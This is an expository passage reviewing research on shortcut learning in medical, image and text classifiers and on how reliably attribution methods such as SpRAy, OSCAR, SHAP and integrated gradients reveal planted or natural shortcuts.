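Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This network produced the heatmap of the metal token, a heatmap that Bell and Wang attribute to the pneumonia model. The heatmap therefore shows only that the token identifies the hospital. Covering the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

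The evidence that pneumonia models used the hospital as a shortcut comes from a different experiment. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
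|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model appeared to perform at the hospitals it was trained on. At the outside hospital, it did no better than the balanced model and probably did worse. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

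Restricting a model to one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing which scanner took an image could help predict the diagnosis.

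### Chest drains and surgical ink

Some marks in medical images result from a clinician's actions. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a drain. Zech and colleagues point out that drains are common in the NIH's X-rays of pneumothorax, so a network could learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than the air. In an emergency department, it might then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing at other hospitals might not reveal this problem, because doctors everywhere use drains.

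Zech and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) later sorted test X-rays by whether they showed a drain and found that a network was much worse at detecting pneumothorax in the X-rays without one. This comparison doesn't require an attribution map, but someone has to think of sorting the images by whether they show a drain.

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, which makes the ink a surrogate for their suspicion. Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed harmless moles with and without ink around them and found that a network rated the marked ones more likely to be melanoma. Their heatmaps also highlighted the ink, but the paired photographs are stronger evidence because the mole was the same in both.

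### Searching many maps at once

People can look at only so many heatmaps, and a shortcut may appear in a small share of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It has six steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture in a class, such as all the horses.
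2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 squares and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most like it.
4. Embed the graph, which means giving each map a few coordinates that place linked maps close together.
5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates.
6. Inspect examples from each cluster and decide whether what they highlight is a legitimate basis for the prediction.

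The embedding uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ has each map's total link strength on its diagonal. Suppose there are four maps. Maps 1 and 2 highlight a rider and have a link of strength 1, as do maps 3 and 4, which highlight a watermark. A weak link of 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1.1 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

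and its eigenvalues are about 0, 0.1, 2.0 and 2.1. Without the weak link, the first two would both be exactly zero, one for each separate group. With it, two are still close to zero before a large jump, called an eigengap, so the graph has two main groups. The eigenvector for 0.1 is proportional to (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1). Used as coordinates, these numbers place the two rider maps at one end and the two watermark maps at the other.

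SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps for horses. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. The neural network's maps for horses formed a single group.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane images, this usually added plain blue bands of sky, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted those bands. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

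### How accurately SpRAy sorts images

The PASCAL results show that SpRAy can find an unexpected shortcut, but they don't measure how many images it sorts correctly. Delzer and Bender (2026) measured this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, because many methods for correcting a model require knowing which images contain the shortcut. They trained networks on small datasets with planted shortcuts. In the version shown below, each dataset had 1,000 images in two classes. The shortcut pointed to the right class in 98% of the images, leaving a rare group of 10 images in each class where it pointed to the wrong one.

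| Planted shortcut | Rare group of 10 images | Images SpRAy placed in the group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark squares on a dark background | 10 | 10 |
| Background brightness | Bright squares on a bright background | 11 | 9 |
| Strength of a watermark | Non-smiling faces with a strong watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Strength of a watermark | Smiling faces with a faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
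| Hospital's colouring of tissue | Tumours from the hospital with few tumour images | 11 | 8 |
| Hospital's colouring of tissue | Healthy tissue from the hospital with few healthy images | No usable groups | – |
| Gender, when predicting blond hair | Both rare groups | No usable groups | – |

SpRAy was nearly perfect for background brightness, but its accuracy fell to 20% for non-smiling faces with a strong watermark. Only 2% of all non-smiling faces had a strong watermark, so the group of 30 contained ten times the usual share, and a person who looked through it might well notice the pattern. But a correction method that treated all 30 as examples of the rare group would be wrong about 24 of them.

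SpRAy first succeeded by detecting watermarks in PASCAL, but this test was harder. Every face had a watermark, and only its strength varied, whereas a fifth of the PASCAL horse pictures had one and the rest had none. A group of 10 images may also be too small and varied to form a recognizable pattern.

A second version of each dataset had only one rare group. On these versions, the results for brightness were again nearly perfect, but SpRAy produced no usable groups for the watermark or gender, and it assigned about a third of the healthy tissue images to the wrong hospital. On a medical dataset with a natural shortcut, the size of ovarian follicles, between 63% and 97% of the images in each group were correctly grouped.

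In other cases, SpRAy grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, and faces by the colour of the background. Either could be an accidental shortcut that the network used, but Delzer and Bender didn't test this.

Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reached these results. They tried four automatic clustering algorithms, but only DBSCAN produced usable groups, and only occasionally. So they plotted the embedded maps in two dimensions and, after trying many settings, drew the clusters by hand. The best network layer for computing the maps also depended on the shortcut, with an early layer working better for brightness and late layers for most other shortcuts.

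Maps that looked clear to a person didn't necessarily sort well, and some unclear ones sorted very well. Sorting requires maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups.

### Comparing a model with one trained on the suspected attribute

An analyst who already suspects a particular attribute can ask a narrower question than SpRAy does. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduce a method called OSCAR for this purpose. Suppose the concern is that a network for detecting pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, relies on the patient's sex. OSCAR compares three networks:

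- the tested network, which may have learned the shortcut
- an attribute network, trained to predict sex from the same kind of X-ray
- a reference network, trained to detect effusion on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes

OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking of the regions for each network. If the tested network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. Some resemblance is innocent, since any network that reads chest X-rays is likely to use the middle of the picture more than the corners. OSCAR therefore removes what the reference network can explain, using a partial correlation:

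$$\rho_{TA \cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TR}\,\rho_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TR}^2)(1-\rho_{AR}^2)}}$$

Here $T$, $A$ and $R$ are the rankings of the tested, attribute and reference networks, and each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose $T$ and $A$ have a correlation of 0.6. If each also has a correlation of 0.8 with $R$, the partial correlation is −0.11, so the reference accounts for all the resemblance. If each has a correlation of only 0.3 with $R$, the partial correlation is 0.56, and most of the resemblance remains. A companion map shows how much each region contributes to the result.

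Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in face photographs, effusion and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, they trained the tested network on 10,000 images, only 50 of which went against the shortcut. With one common type of network, the partial correlations were about 0.96 for faces, 0.91 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. With a second type, they were about 0.85 for faces and 0.78 for X-rays.

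To test whether OSCAR always produces high partial correlations, the researchers gradually added more training images that went against the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose, as it should when a network relies less on a shortcut. The partial correlation fell, approaching zero for X-rays and becoming negative for faces.

Another common test checks whether a simple classifier can recover the attribute from the network's internal features. It would not have detected this change. For faces, the AUC for recovering gender was 0.982 in the most biased network and 0.972 in the balanced one, so both networks encoded gender even though they differed greatly in how much they relied on it.

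OSCAR's result is still a correlation between locations. Two networks can use the same region for different reasons. For example, at the base of the lungs, one may respond to fluid and the other to the shadow of breast tissue in front of it. The method also needs roughly aligned images, a record of the suspected attribute and enough varied data to train the reference network. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions usually have similar attributions, so the p-values are probably too small.

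### Finding several shortcuts in one dataset

Averaging a whole dataset into a single ranking can hide a shortcut that occurs in only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, adapt OSCAR to keep the images separate. For each image, they compute a shortcut map of the regions that support the resemblance between the tested and attribute networks, and a task map of the regions that support the tested network's resemblance to the reference network. They then use non-negative matrix factorization to describe each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups. Shortcut maps need careful reading because a region can count as support when both networks rank it unusually low, as well as when both rank it high.

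The researchers applied this method to five datasets and two types of network. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. In one group of faces, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Most of these images showed blond men, who were rare in the training data. The paper displays the two groups with the most errors for each network and dataset, so this group is not representative.

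To check whether the groups could help an auditor, the researchers found the patterns and their error rates in half of the test images, then used them to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors in every dataset. An auditor who has recorded the attribute can compute errors by subgroup without any maps, so the maps mainly add information about where in the image the problem may lie.

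The researchers tested that information by masking an eighth of each image, choosing regions from the shortcut map, from the task map or at random. Masking task regions reduced accuracy more than masking random ones for every dataset and network except one network on skin lesions. Masking shortcut regions often left accuracy intact or improved it, but had an inconsistent effect on the accuracy gap between subgroups, which narrowed for chest X-rays and widened for pictures of birds in which the background was the shortcut. Masking an eighth of such a picture leaves most of the background visible, so it is a poor test of a shortcut spread across the whole image.

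## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Experimenters can measure how often attributions are wrong by planting a shortcut themselves. The cases from hospitals, factories and image collections can't show this because nobody knew beforehand what the model relied on. Experimenters add a mark to the training examples of one class, train a model, check by other means that the model relies on the mark, and then see whether the attributions point to it. Running the same attributions on a model that doesn't rely on the mark measures false alarms. Delzer and Bender used this design to test how well SpRAy sorts attribution maps, and other researchers have used it to test the maps themselves.

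### Making sure the model relies on the mark

A model may ignore a planted mark, so experimenters need to check that it uses the mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment in which the background of each photograph perfectly matched the label, dog or bird. The experimenters had assumed that a correct attribution map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could also classify from the animal alone, so the correct map was unknown.

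They solve this by making the rest of the picture less predictive of the label. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and reverse it otherwise, then add the mark according to the new label. At $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original picture predicts them, and a model that scores well above 50% must be using the mark. At $r = 0.8$, a model that ignores the mark can be right at most 80% of the time on average.

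A model can also use the absence of a mark. If only the positive class has a watermark in the top corner, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to that corner as correct in both classes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check whether a model relies on a planted mark by editing test images. If the mark accompanies class A in the training data, they add it to test images that the model assigns to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to class A. They treat a model as relying on the mark if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every mark in the study.

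Neither check uses attributions. As Zhou and colleagues point out, someone who already suspects a mark can compare the model's outputs with and without it. Attribution maps are most useful for marks that nobody suspects, so a fair test has to include such marks.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three shortcuts in images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Doctors use hand X-rays to estimate how mature a child's bones are, and in these the shortcut appeared only on X-rays of children in the pre-puberty category.

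The experiments tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network. The experiments compared the resulting maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

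Their three measures compare different pairs of maps:

- The known-signal measure compares the relying model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. It should be high.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the relying model with a normal one on images without the mark. If it is high, the maps give an analyst who has only such images no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models on images with the mark. If it is high, a normal model looks as though it relies on the mark. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

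The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Mark and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: relying model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both models, marked images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: both models, unmarked images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
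| Blur: relying model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both models, marked images | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Blur: both models, unmarked images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When the analyst knew about the tag and had images that contained it, the maps highlighted it. The stripes gave similar results. But the second row shows that maps of a normal model also highlighted the tag, though less strongly. Only the gap between the first two rows reflects reliance. It ranges from 0.09 to 0.21, but almost disappears for the dog photographs. With the plain gradient, the normal model's map was closer to the ideal than the relying model's map (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless the analyst can compare the map with one from a model known to ignore the tag.

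Blur was much harder to detect. It has no outline of its own, and the maps from the model that relied on it had little in common with the ideal map. The size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal a mark that the analyst doesn't know about, but their cause-for-concern figures don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps of unmarked hands were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so reliance on the tag may have changed the maps even when no tag was present. However, two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. An analyst with a single model has nothing to compare it with, and a map of an untagged hand can't show a tag. The conclusion is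 therefore reasonable for that analyst, though this argument supports it more than the measurements do.

The same study tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when someone thought to define them as concepts, and it missed the blur.

Two experiments with chest X-rays were more encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) also planted confounders, and SHAP exposed them comparatively well. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces its own explanations, including one overall picture for each disease. After its developers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the picture for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the picture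 for fluid in the lungs, although they had not planted it for that condition. The two conditions tend to occur together, so the tag had become a surrogate for both. Both experiments used visible marks, which are easier to detect with attributions.

### How much of the map falls on the mark

When labels are assigned at random, close to 100% of the attribution should fall on the planted mark, because nothing else in the picture helps the model. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They assigned the labels at random and made one of five changes to the positive images: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They analysed the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate.

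None of the five attribution methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. A random map would have averaged 40%, because the region covered 40% of the picture. Nearly a third of SHAP's attribution fell on pixels that could not have helped the model.

Performance also depended on the mark. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have been relying more on the planted change, but only SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose steadily with accuracy. SHAP was better at finding watermarks in large type than small type. This is a disadvantage in practice, since people can usually find conspicuous marks without help.

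When the original picture is partly informative, the credit should be shared, and Shapley's rule gives a limit on how. Take a network that is always right, with $r = 0.8$. Its accuracy is 0.5 if it has no information, 1 with the mark alone, at most 0.8 with the rest of the picture alone and 1 with both. If the rest of the picture reaches the full 0.8, the two shares are

$$v(\text{mark}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

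$$v(\text{rest}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.15$$

The mark should then get 70% of the credit, and more if the network relies less on the bird. Zhou and colleagues varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. With SHAP, attribution to watermarks declined as expected. For the other kinds of change, even SHAP attributions did not follow the expected decline, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

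One recommendation is that developers test their chosen attribution method before anyone interprets a real model. They would train a model that has to use a known feature, apply the method and see whether it highlights that feature.

### Watermarks that carry no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, challenge the standard reading of the horse watermark. They ask whether attribution methods highlight a watermark because the model learned to use it or because it stands out in the picture. To separate the two explanations, they took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small networks on each, using five random splits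 of the data and five starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The average AUCs were:

| Training data | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows shortcut learning. Networks trained on linked data had an AUC of 0.92 while the link held and 0.79 once it was broken. Networks trained on balanced data were unaffected.

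If attributions reveal shortcuts, the watermark should get much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average for the whole image, so that 1 means nothing special. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark added:

| Method | Trained on linked | Trained on balanced | Trained without watermarks |
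|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε rule) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (αβ rule) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector, no model | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Deconvolution is an older method that projects a network's internal activity back onto the pixels. The two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation differ in how they treat positive and negative contributions. The edge detector only measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

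Every method highlighted the watermark in every group of networks, including those that had never seen one in training. In the same cat pictures without the watermark, the pixels in the watermark's position scored between 0.99 and 1.24. With integrated gradients, adding the watermark raised the score by 0.78 in networks that had learned the shortcut and by 0.69 in networks that had not learned it, so most of the increase that an analyst might attribute to the shortcut would have appeared without it.

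A statistical model of the scores led to the same conclusion. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on linked or balanced data explained 2% to 3%. Watermarks in random positions gave equivalent results.

### Reversed colours and changes in lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures look the same and contain the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area received when there was no watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained on linked or balanced data. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still highlighted the watermark.

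A one-pixel model shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is twice the pixel's brightness, and the brightness is 0.9. Compared with a baseline of zero, the pixel's score is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. On the reversed scale, the pixel is 0.1 and the weight is −2, so the score is −0.2. The model is the same apart from a constant, but the size of the score has fallen by a factor of nine because zero now means white instead of black. Using an average brightness of 0.5 as the baseline avoids the problem, since the score is then 0.8 on both scales. The experiment with reversed colours therefore partly shows the risk of using a zero baseline, which many people do by default for images.

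In a further test, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, they linked lightness to class by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer linked to class. Yet for four of the five attribution methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, regardless of what the network had learned.

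Deconvolution was the exception: it gave lightness more importance in altered images only when the network had learned the shortcut, as a useful method should. But it had been no better than the others at separating linked from balanced watermarks, so this success is hard to generalize.

### How far the salience result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image, such as brightness and edges, affect attributions far more than what the model has learned does. Their evidence for false alarms is convincing, since attributions for the balanced networks looked almost the same as those for the networks with a shortcut. Their broader conclusion about image properties is less secure.

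The study compares importance with how informative the watermark was in training, not with how much the network relied on it. A network that has never seen a watermark can still react to one. This seems to have happened in the bottom row of the AUC table, where accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had watermarks and to 0.85 on the linked version. A balanced network may also use watermark pixels as suppressors, to recover the part of the picture underneath. In both cases, some attribution to the watermark correctly reflects reliance, but it is still a false alarm for someone looking for shortcuts. Measuring how much each network's output changed when the watermark appeared would show how much of the attribution is due to this reliance.

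Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of the scores by taking absolute values before averaging. In a network that uses the watermark as evidence of dogs, the watermark should consistently push the prediction towards "dog", whereas there is no reason to expect a consistent direction in a balanced network. Signed maps might therefore separate the two kinds of network better.

The researchers used default settings throughout and only one type of network, with three convolutional layers. They defend the defaults by arguing that most users have no known answer to tune a method against. This is a fair description of practice, but the experiments don't show whether a better baseline would have helped.

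All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it was informative, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The attributions therefore contain some information about what the networks learned, but it appears only in averages over many images and several networks. An analyst who looks at maps from one model cannot extract it.

The evidence from the original horse study is stronger than this might suggest. Lapuschkin and colleagues got heatmaps of the watermark for only one of their two models. Salience alone would not predict this difference, although the models' very different designs confound the comparison. Tests with edited pictures also showed directly that this model relied on the watermark, and that evidence doesn't depend on the heatmaps. There seems to be no published reply to Clark and colleagues yet.

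### Shortcuts missing from the test image

Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the networks detect the watermark and predict the negative class by default when they don't find it. Also, methods such as LIME work by hiding parts of the image, which can remove a watermark more easily than add one.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of the misclassified sheep, they made a map with Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the regions to which a network's later layers respond. The map mostly highlighted the sheep. An analyst who saw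 only that map could conclude that the network had relied on the right part of the picture but had trouble classifying the animal.

Their alternative draws the map on a training picture instead. It has two steps. The first scores how strongly each training example bears on the prediction in question:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

$L$ is the network's error on an example, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of change in the network's parameters that alters that error fastest. Training on one example reduces the error on another if the directions for the two examples agree, and increases it if they oppose each other. The second step takes the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture, to show which parts of the picture affect the score most.

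For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. When Bacha and George added the square to a growing share of the training pictures, the network got worse at recognizing sheep and the maps assigned more importance to the square. This increase matters because a red square is as conspicuous as a white watermark, and a method that responded only to conspicuous features would not be expected to track how much the network relied on the square.

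They also checked the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, trained the network on those pixels for one more step and measured the change in error on a test picture. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, the error fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.08.

The method needs access to the training data, which auditors of someone else's model often lack. The evidence on planted shortcuts comes from one kind of mark and one pair of animals. Adebayo and colleagues earlier tested a related approach, which ranks training images by influence without drawing a map on them, and concluded that the analyst had to start from a test image containing the mark. The sheep experiment suggests that the analyst can also start from an error caused by a missing mark, if they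 notice the error.

### Words planted in text

Text gives attribution methods an easier task in one respect, because the shortcut is a word that either comes top of the ranking or doesn't. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

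- A single word gives away the label.
- A word gives away the label only if a second word is also present.
- The order of two words gives away the label, and neither word does so alone.

The last two imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a review, where no single word is enough. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each real dataset by 20% with synthetic examples containing the shortcut. They then checked in two ways whether models relied on it. On new synthetic examples, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The planted words were therefore the only useful information in those examples.

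They tested two kinds of model: an LSTM, an older design that reads a text in sequence, and BERT, a language model from Google. The score is the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the top, counting only the first place for a one-word shortcut and the first two for a pair. For the shorter film reviews, which average 20 words, the results were:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
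|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. For BERT, it scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and its lowest score was 0.87. For the LSTM, it usually found only one word of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that skip over layers, but they didn't test this.

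Small technical choices greatly affected how well the methods found planted shortcuts. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to a single importance score. Using the list's Euclidean length works well for BERT. Averaging the entries lets positive and negative values cancel, and the method's score for finding one-word shortcuts in the short reviews falls from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used averages, found planted words in the same reviews only 12% to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the zero baseline with the [MASK] token, which BERT uses for a hidden word, raised the method's score from 0.29 to 0.71.

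A developer can't choose an attribution method by testing it only on the simplest shortcut. Gradient times input scored perfectly on single-word shortcuts in the LSTM on all three datasets, but on the longer film reviews it scored only 0.35 for a shortcut word that worked only together with a second word.

These results come from one training run per model. Bastings and colleagues also did not measure false alarms, because they scored the methods only on models that had learned the shortcut. An artificial word might rank high in any model because it is unusual, much as the watermark did in networks trained without watermarks. Ruling this out would require a model trained on texts in which the planted words appear equally often with both labels.

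Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which in some networks set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network classified more than 97% of new reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of attention was 10.3%. An analyst relying on attention would have missed the shortcut, even though the predictions depended entirely on it.

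Models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone did much better on the same reviews. They were trained to select between 7% and 15% of the words, and all but one found the articles almost as well as was possible with that share. But when Zhou and colleagues added articles unrelated to the label, the models often selected those too.

### Why the results depend on the type of data

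The scores for images and text aren't directly comparable. Finding one planted word among 20 counts as complete success even if the other words also receive substantial attribution, whereas Zhou and colleagues penalized all attribution outside the altered region of an image. Some of the apparent advantage of text comes from this difference in scoring.

Image and text data also differ. A pixel's brightness and its contrast with its neighbours can affect its attribution whether or not the model has learned anything from it. An image shortcut such as blur is spread over thousands of pixels and has no boundary for a map to show, whereas a planted word is a single unit. Text has shortcuts without boundaries too, such as writing style or grammar, but Bastings and colleagues left these out because a person would struggle to recognize them from highlighted words.

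In a table, each column means the same thing in every row, and there are no edges or bright areas to attract attribution. Experimenters can plant a surrogate by simulating its causes. Carriero and colleagues simulated data in which insulin prescriptions stood in for diabetes. SHAP ranked insulin highest, which counts as a success because it exposed the surrogate the model depended on.

Correlation between columns is the typical problem in tabular data, and even weak correlation disturbed the rankings in Cickovic and Serafino's experiments. A planted-shortcut test should therefore keep the correlations of the real table. If the planted column is independent of the others, the test omits the main source of error and makes the method look better than it is.

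BERT and the LSTM are small and old by the standards of current language models, and Bastings and colleagues caution that models of a different size or depth may give different results. Since the ranking of methods reversed between these two models, there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for a much larger model that writes text instead of choosing between two labels. The procedure itself is easier to reuse, provided that developers can train or fine-tune a copy of the model on data containing a shortcut they planted.

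## Whether people spot shortcuts from explanations

Even when an attribution map highlights a planted tag, someone still has to notice the tag and conclude that the model is unsafe. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them flawed models together with explanations. In one experiment nearly everyone found the shortcut, but in another most people thought a flawed model was ready to use.

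### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known success comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions, eight of which were correct. The model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

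| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow by looking at the photographs again, or taken the repeated questions as a hint. The predictions alone were also enough to reveal the shortcut, because "snow means wolf" accounts for all ten of them, while recognizing the animals accounts for only eight. The rise from 12 to 25 is large enough that the explanations probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

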